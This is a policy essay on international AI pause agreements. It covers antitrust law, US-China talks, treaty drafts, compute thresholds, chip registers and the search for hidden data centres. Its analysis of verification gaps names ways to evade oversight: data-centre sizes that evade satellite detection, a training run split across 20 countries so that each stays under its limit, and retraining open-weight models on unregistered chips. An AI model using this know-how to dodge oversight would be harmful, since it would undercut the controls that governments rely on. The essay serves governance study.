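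Felstead argues that the legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. If each laboratory decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. A formal pausing agreement carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Alaga and Schuett had imagined that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the problem, though they stressed that they were not experts in antitrust. Felstead is less confident, and observes that the firm commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

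Safety may not be an accepted defence under antitrust law. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. To find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation and, if it lost, triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

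Felstead discusses two ways round the antitrust obstacle. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and they could issue new guidelines explaining when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. Guidelines would reassure the companies, but they would not bind the courts or stop private plaintiffs from suing.

Congress could instead pass a statute requiring developers to stop when their models crossed certain capability thresholds. Companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The statute would also replace the companies' promise to one another with a command from their government. A Chinese laboratory would remain free to continue unless its government gave a similar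 command, and neither government is likely to act without some assurance about the other.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump wrote before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi said the two countries should make sure that AI always remained under human control. Officials had already held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although the Biden administration had also held talks with China on AI in Geneva in 2024.

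After the visit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability. China's State Council, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced the same two measures but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

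Both governments have therefore publicly acknowledged the same commitments, to talk and to open a channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first need a domestic system that required its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports.

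Talks about incidents do not limit development, since a government can tell its rival about every accident and still train larger models each month. They might even make a race easier to tolerate, if they lowered the risk that an accident would start a war. But a shared reporting system could help a later agreement, because officials on each side would learn whom to call and how far to trust what they heard.

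Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, China, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The Chinese account mentioned a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still to be settled. Back in Washington the next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that no one had announced what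 these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. These reports describe talks between the leaders but mention no separate session of the dialogue.

Bessent later named one point of substance, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this point. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and would not restrict what anyone trains. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

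This record is evidence against the view that unknown developers are the main obstacle. The two governments that matter most know each other very well, and their leaders had met three times that year, yet they have promised little more than to keep talking. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

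A president's promise may also not outlast his time in office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has only two years left in office. An American president can make many agreements without the Senate, and a successor can usually abandon them, as Trump did in 2018 with Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. A treaty would be more durable, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

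### States that answer for private developers

A treaty to limit AI could work even if some developers are unknown, because states, rather than developers, would sign it. All states are known, almost every computer is on the territory of one of them, and each state can make and enforce laws on its own territory. The MIRI draft and Plan A both rely on states in this way.

International law gives this reply some support. A state is not normally responsible for everything private people do on its territory, but it is responsible for what they do under its instruction, direction or control. It must also take reasonable steps to stop people from using its territory to harm other states, a duty known as due diligence.

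The best-known case began in 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and Albania had failed to warn approaching ships. So one state can hold another to account without identifying who caused the harm. Britain had difficulty collecting on the judgment, and the two countries settled the claim only in 1992.

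The ruling depended on what Albania must have known. Under an AI agreement, what a government must have known would depend on the size of the project. The smallest cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten thought enforcement might have to catch would, if built from H100s, draw about 13 megawatts before cooling. A government whose grid operator had approved such a connection could hardly claim not to have known about it, though it could plausibly claim not to have known about one eight-chip server in a rented office.

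Due diligence is a duty to make an effort, and a state can fulfil it without achieving the intended result. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state sponsoring a company to mine the deep seabed must do its utmost to make the company follow the rules, and that riskier activities demand more care. But the state does not breach its duty merely because the company breaks the rules.

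An AI agreement written this way could fail without any party violating it. A government might pass a strict law, inspect diligently and still miss a secret training run. The other parties would have no breach to punish, even though the run could have ended the pause.

Drafters can choose a stricter rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. Similar wording in an AI treaty would give governments a strong reason to look for hidden training, though a government that feared punishment might also cover up what it found. The space treaty is easier to enforce because rockets are very hard to launch in secret.

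The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a treaty can reach individuals through their governments. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and must back this with criminal law that also covers its nationals when they act abroad. Each party must also set up a national authority to deal with the international inspectorate and the other parties.

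An AI treaty could copy most of this. Each party would license its large data centres, name an office to report on them, and make it a crime to train a model above the compute threshold. A pseudonymous developer would then be subject to the law of the country where he lived, even if the treaty's negotiators did not know he existed.

Unlike the convention, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 binds states without needing each one's consent. The Council adopted it in 2004, soon after the exposure of the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose obligations on all members. Every state, including any that never joined the weapons treaties, must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must secure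 the relevant materials and control their export.

### Where the state's promise fails

Some states lack the means to keep such a promise. Many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took years to pass the laws it requires, and some of those laws are still incomplete. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 reviews states' reports and matches states that need help with those that offer it, but it cannot punish a state for falling behind. A law against large training runs is fairly easy to write but harder to enforce, because enforcement takes inspectors who understand data centres, and few governments employ any.

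An AI developer could look for the state least able to check its compliance. The Seabed Disputes Chamber warned of a similar danger in seabed mining, where companies might register in sponsoring states "of convenience" to escape strict rules. It therefore held poor states to the same general standard as rich ones. This removes a legal advantage of moving to a weak state, but not the practical advantage of facing fewer inspectors.

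A company can get around national restrictions without moving, by renting computing power abroad. TechRadar reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, because Chinese organisations were using them to rent hardware they could not buy. Responsibility could fall on the state where the chips are, the customer's home state or the state that allowed the export. If a treaty does not specify which of them must act, each can leave the matter to the others.

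Other states have the means to control developers but would rather not use them. Such a state can stay outside a treaty, or sign it and quietly tolerate a developer whose violations are useful to it. It may also run the forbidden project itself. Rivals can already identify these governments and may know what they are doing, so better identification would not solve this problem.

A Security Council resolution could bind even states that had not joined an agreement, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto one. After Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, it is difficult to imagine an American vote in favour. Resolution 1540 also defines a non-state actor as a person or body not acting under the lawful authority of any state. If the Council used the same definition for AI, it would exclude a laboratory licensed by its own government. Such a resolution could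 therefore help to restrain volunteers and criminals once the leading powers had accepted a limit, but it could not impose that limit on the powers' own laboratories.

Networks spread across many countries pose a different problem, which can arise even when every state involved is competent and sincere. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and volunteers in 20 countries contribute equally to a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The run is four times the limit, but each country hosts only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the limit. If national laws count only computing on national territory, no volunteer has broken the law.

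Careful drafting could close this loophole. A state could make it a crime to contribute knowingly to any run above the threshold, wherever the other machines were, and could apply the rule to its nationals abroad, as states must under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The parties would also have to share evidence, since each would see only a twentieth of the computing. The police would still need a suspect or a machine to start from. If a contributor uses a pseudonym and routes his traffic through other countries, the parties may not know which state has the duty to stop him.

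## What the draft agreements require, and whom their thresholds catch

An agreement on AI can cover developers without naming them all in advance by requiring states to list the machines that a dangerous training run would need. Anyone planning such a run would then have to use a listed machine or break the law. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, first published in November 2025, sets out such a scheme in detail. When they republished it in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they saw no political will to do so.

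The draft's first article forbids each party to develop artificial superintelligence or to let anyone else develop it on its territory. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could show that a half-trained model would have that ability, so the draft presumes that any development exceeding the agreed limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore have to measure a training run, but not establish what its developer intended.

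### Two governments in charge

Any state could join the coalition, but it would be governed by an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the thresholds. If delay would be dangerous, the head of this body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

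Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that the two countries have to lead the agreement and that it has to cover everyone else.

Any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host state must grant access within 24 hours of the Council calling for one. But the Council's two members, the United States and China, must both agree first, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. To partly offset this, the draft has both countries run independent verification programmes, with access to everything the technical body learns.

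### Three bands of training

The draft lets developers do training runs below 10^22 FLOP without getting permission or telling anyone. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Between those figures, the government responsible must report the run before it starts and give the technical body access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the site and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, to keep out algorithms invented since the agreement. The technical body can also examine the model during training and order a pause.

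This middle band starts low enough to include training runs that many university departments could afford. In a later post about its thresholds, MIRI put the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run at the bottom of the band, 10^22 FLOP, costs about $10,000. Two governments would have to send inspectors to each project in the band, unless the technical body set up a simpler procedure for the harmless ones.

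Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The developers of many had published the weights, and no treaty could recall those copies. The draft therefore sets a separate limit for existing models. People could keep using them and make small changes, but could not legally train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

### A register of chips

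Each party would have to find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building are enough to exceed that threshold. Chips in separate places count as one cluster if fast connections link them or they work together on a task.

The party then submits a register giving the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and updates it at least every 90 days. The party must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

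The register lists hardware, so a developer who rents computing power need not appear on it. The coalition learns of that developer only when someone proposes a run above 10^22 FLOP. The scheme needs chips to be "identifiable" in the sense of locatable, and leaves each state to deal with the people who use them. This lets it cope as developers come and go.

Large data centres could stay where they are, with the same owners, once inspectors had installed their equipment. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would rely on cameras, power measurements and reruns of the work that operators had declared. They could also restrict the cabling between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a site with slow connections could serve users but not easily train a large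 model. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The document sets conflicting deadlines for the smallest clusters. The treaty text gives parties 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster. An appendix has parties register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the rest.

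Most AI chips are in a few large facilities, so even the slower schedule would cover most of the world's AI computing power within weeks. It would cover last the clusters that a small or unknown group could afford. Scher and colleagues admit that a limit of 16 would be hard to enforce, because owners may not declare their chips and small sites are difficult to find.

### Why a few suppliers make the register possible

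New chips are easier to register than old ones because most depend on the same three firms, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data as fast as the processor needs it. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, with no competitor operating on a similar scale.

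Inspectors at a small number of plants could therefore record nearly every new AI chip. Under the draft, they would track each chip from fabrication to installation in a registered cluster, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten regard the option of halting production as the fallback that makes the scheme credible. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether because they would have to deal with only a handful of factories and suppliers.

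Under the draft, a party can normally sell chips to another party but needs the Council's consent to sell chipmaking equipment. An AI chip is useful for a few years, whereas a factory can produce new ones for many. A state might also join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. The Council could also cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

Taiwan, where TSMC is based, poses a diplomatic problem because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. International inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States.

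China is also developing its own supply chain. As a founding member, it would have to open its plants to inspectors, but the United States would want to know that it had declared all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to change if dangerous systems need much less computing power, since simpler factories would then be enough. Monitoring factories also can't account for chips that manufacturers have already sold.

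### A much harder list to draw up

A limit on compute would soon stop restricting AI capabilities if researchers kept finding ways to do more with the same amount. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The draft would therefore ban or supervise research into better AI chips, methods for training outside monitored sites, and ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train.

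To enforce this, governments would need a list of people. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named for six well-known models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that don't name their contributors, they estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with people in neighbouring fields, and American and Chinese officials could interview some of them.

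Officials could keep track of a few thousand people at well-known companies, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have some technical knowledge. The draft's commentary concedes that work on an alternative to current methods might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Such a group would have no large cluster to register, and officials might not know who its members are. The research ban therefore depends on identifiable people more than the hardware limits do.

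### How the other drafts differ

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would build more of the enforcement into the chips. A chip might block computation beyond a set amount, or stop working unless an authority renewed its licence. A global register, identity checks on buyers and limits on production would support these controls. The paper gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list the same figure as the threshold for a ban.

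*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, assigns much of the work to national regulators. According to the forum essay *Local detours on a narrow path*, these regulators would license AI development with "adequate independence from political decision-making". They would also enforce restrictions on superintelligence and on AI that improves itself, and approve a system for use only if its developer had made a valid case for its safety. The essay's author doubts that such independence is realistic, and uses examples from Chinese regulation to show how domestic politics can undermine enforcement.

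*Keep the Future Human*, by Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre, describes a pause that begins with one country. In his example, the US government asks every company that is based in America, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift its own pause if they refuse. A licensing system follows within about a year. Each licence could cover a small amount of computation, so that an authority could shut a model down by declining to renew its licence.

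Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a date as its limit. In the group's *AI 2040* scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. Scher and colleagues set no end date and would lift restrictions only once the dangers had been dealt with.

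Semafor describes Plan A as a temporary pause in frontier research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls it an arms control deal under which the two countries would jointly regulate frontier development. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how governments would see all use of compute but provides no procedures for making decisions. The MIRI draft does give its Executive Council a procedure, but the council may decide very little because its two members must agree on everything.

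In the table below, the figures for *A Narrow Path* and the licensing thresholds for *Keep the Future Human* come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Draft | Parties | Upper limit | What it bans | What it licenses or supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Coalition led by the United States and China, open to all states | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | Training above the limit; some AI and chip research | Training from 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
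| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Global | 10^25 FLOP | Training above the limit | Chips and their buyers |
| *A Narrow Path* | States with independent regulators | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 operations a second | Training and clusters above the limits | Training from 10^25 FLOP; clusters from 10^17 operations a second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | United States first, then other countries | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 operations a second for running a model | Training and use above the limits | Training from 10^25 FLOP; clusters from 10^18 operations a second |
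| Plan A | United States and China | No superintelligence before 2040 | Frontier research, temporarily | Frontier development, under joint regulation |

### What each threshold would catch

The upper limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand, which makes a great difference to how many people an agreement has to watch. To see how much, take the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, 16 H100s. Each chip can perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve half their top speed, and call this realistic but optimistic. The cluster then performs

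16 × (2 × 9.9 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second.

It reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. With 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation, it takes twice as long. The next table extends the 8-bit calculation to other thresholds and shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish in 90 days and what they would cost at the 2025 price.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed for 90 days | Cost of those chips |
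|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7.3 days | 2 | $60,000 |
| 10^23 | 73 days | 13 | $400,000 |
| 10^24 | 2 years | 130 | $4 million |
| 10^25 | 20 years | 1,300 | $40 million |
| 10^27 | 2,000 years | 130,000 | $4 billion |

The MIRI draft's chip registration threshold supports its limit on training new models fairly well. Someone with 16 unregistered chips would have to run them continuously for two years to reach the banned level, and MIRI notes that such an unusually long run might be detected. The limit on retraining existing models is much harder to enforce. The same 16 chips could pass that limit, 10^23 FLOP, in about ten weeks, so a group could download an open-weight model and illegally retrain it beyond the limit using chips that it need not register and that inspectors would not monitor.

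*A Narrow Path* uses a speed limit in a similar way, but at a much larger scale. A cluster performing 10^19 operations a second, roughly 10,000 H100s at full speed, would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which would give other parties plenty of time to notice.

An agreement that sets its limit at 10^27 FLOP would have few developers to monitor, because few can spend billions of dollars on chips. But the largest training run known by late 2025 had used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the limit, so the agreement would have allowed every model known at the time.

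A ban at 10^24 FLOP would have covered all the leading models of 2025, but anyone with a few million dollars could break it, or about one million if they rented the chips. A reader of MIRI's post pointed out that the limit is also far below those in existing law. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose a systemic risk, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26, though neither law bans training above its threshold.

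MIRI chose the lower figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff, where braking is sensible. It also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model by then. MIRI acknowledges that higher thresholds are easier to monitor and that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips, but gives these points little weight. That is reasonable if a single undetected breach at a higher level could be fatal, but it means the draft requires a more complete register than MIRI expects governments to achieve.

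### Objections to counting compute

Compute is an uncertain guide to danger. Scaling laws predict a model's error, but MIRI accepts that no one knows what level of error would correspond to superintelligence. It calls its threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, would not be enough to produce superintelligence. It still prefers a limit on compute because nobody can test a model's abilities before training it.

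Another reader of the post thought superintelligence might take as little as 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, and the reader argued that any plan should avoid needing one. If that guess is right, a register of chips would be of little use, and the agreement would have to rely almost entirely on its ban on research.

Operations are also an incomplete measure of hardware. Two clusters with the same nominal speed may move data in and out of memory, or between chips, at different speeds, which affects what they can train. Al Ramiah and colleagues agree that these differences matter but think they are too complicated for a clear trigger. They would leave such details to the investigation that follows once a developer crosses the threshold.

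Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold as algorithms improve, using broad tests of capability. If a new model matched the previous best with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold. Capability tests can fill this role because they no longer have to predict every danger. But the panel would learn of an improvement only after someone had trained a model with it and disclosed the result, which a secret developer would not do. The paper recommends a substantial safety margin to allow for inaccurate tests.

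The most difficult objection is that some models now give better answers if they use more compute while working on a problem, which a limit on training does not restrict. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a separate limit on running a model, equal to about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Scher and colleagues rely instead on stopping before any model exists that would be dangerous to run. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence.

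Developers have released more capable models since then. If that judgement no longer holds, inspectors would have to check what existing models were doing, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues do not know how difficult that would be, and warn that verification could become impossible if capabilities advance far enough before an agreement takes effect.

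## Finding computing power that nobody has declared

A chip register that relies on owners' declarations will miss any chips they don't declare. An agreement can therefore deal with a developer nobody suspects only if its parties can find undeclared hardware.

### Three tasks, one of them a search

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement. They divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring as factories produce them, and finding existing chips that nobody monitors.

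Inspectors already know the addresses of the data centres that hold monitored chips and the factories that make new ones. As a fallback, they can shut down a data centre or halt chip production without knowing who might want to cheat. They can't shut down a site with hidden chips until they find it. An unknown developer who rents monitored chips or tries to buy new ones would run into existing controls, but only a search can catch one who already owns hidden chips.

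Inspectors would do most of their searching at the start of an agreement. If they track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow, and it gradually becomes obsolete. A government that saw an agreement coming could still set chips aside beforehand.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly divide the problem into checking the uses that owners declare and checking that there are no others. They point out that a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of misuse at monitored sites and 90% of diversions of new chips, but only 30% of hidden sites. The agreement's real detection rate is then 30%, and more cameras in registered data centres would not raise it.

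Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of the proposals and found that they concentrate on chips already under monitoring rather than on finding undeclared ones. Two of the drafts described earlier, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and the other in *Keep the Future Human*, include none of the methods for finding hidden sites that the comparison covered.

### Who owns the chips, and where they are

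Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI mostly from public sources, has come closest to a public census of AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixed group of other owners.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the researchers produce these figures by estimating total sales and dividing them among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The figures are good evidence of roughly how many chips Microsoft owns, but because nobody tracked individual chips, they would not reveal that a few thousand had gone missing. They also don't show which country the chips are in, and Epoch estimates the number smuggled into China separately.

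Many of the "other" owners are well known, including smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-supported computing projects, and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could probably trace many of these chips too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. The bound is loose, since a million chips is far more than any of the draft agreements would let a developer keep unmonitored.

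Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors could therefore account for most of it by dealing with five companies.

A list of owners would still omit some of the most important developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes those chips to the cloud companies. In September 2026, Epoch began publishing separate estimates of the chips that five leading developers use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), but the rental arrangements for any given building are often secret.

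Finding data centers is harder than identifying their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the chips. That figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites. It measures computing power rather than the number of chips. Epoch had located about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then.

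By September 2026, Epoch's database had grown to cover 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46% in December, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch roughly tripled its coverage in about a year without any power to inspect sites. But it was looking mainly for large sites, many of them announced by their owners, so its results are little evidence of how well it would find sites that owners wanted to hide.

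### How small a site can observers recognise?

Epoch's search for Amazon's data centres in Mississippi shows how researchers can locate such facilities. Its team learned from press reports that Amazon had sites in Madison County. They then searched satellite images of the area, found large buildings on newly cleared land, and matched them to a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

Cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation together usually distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. In America the generators normally need an air-quality permit, which often lists their number and size. Similar work is possible abroad. In an analysis published in November 2026, Epoch estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

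These signs are weaker at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider three sizes, beginning with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which they assume draw about 10 megawatts. (The earlier figure of 13 megawatts assumed servers running at their maximum rating.) Such a site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it gives off enough heat to need cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with an array of towers stands out.

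A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and its air-conditioning resembles the units on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records also reveal large data centres more easily than small ones. A utility would notice a constant 10-megawatt load, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above that size at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check one by one. A 100-kilowatt load would not stand out among those of the millions of ordinary-sized American businesses. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation to see its records, whereas any state with satellites can photograph another's territory.

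Whether this matters depends on the limit an agreement sets. The next table combines the three sizes with the training speeds used earlier, which assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually heavy cooling for the size of the building | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
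| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Similar to a small commercial building | 4 months | 3.2 years | 320 years |

Any single site too small to recognise would need more than three years to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a site the size of a shipping container could exceed it in four months. The MIRI draft, which is the strictest, therefore depends on finding the sites that are hardest to detect, and this will get harder as better chips fit the same computing power into smaller buildings.

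The 10,000 figure is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that it rests on a single open-source analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested software for spotting data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

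The figure may also be too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out owners hiding sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide. Epoch knows of large commercial data centres with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

Recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than finding one when nobody knows where to look. Epoch says it may miss sites below 100 megawatts, ten times the size at which Clymer's software worked perfectly. A worldwide search would also produce false alarms. If software checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 sites to rule out. They would need other evidence to decide which to visit first.

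### Evidence from people

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence of compliance. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state could defeat them.

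Nobody can attach a sensor or an interception device to a chip they don't know about, so a search for hidden sites has to rely heavily on people. In the whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues describe, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared and report anything false. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for an employer or a government to silence employees. Anonymous channels and financial rewards could also encourage them to report.

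Reporting by insiders works better when more people know the secret. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. For a project with 287 people, the number OpenAI credited in its paper on GPT-4, the chance that at least one reports it is 76% a year. For a project with 20 people, it is under 10%, slightly less than the 11% that was enough to deter cheating in the earlier model under fairly favourable assumptions. A government could also choose staff who are much less likely to talk, and projects will need fewer staff as AI takes over more of the engineering.

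Scher and colleagues expect some whistleblowers to come forward because they fear superintelligence. They also suggest that states could pay for genuine reports, but warn that other governments might see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

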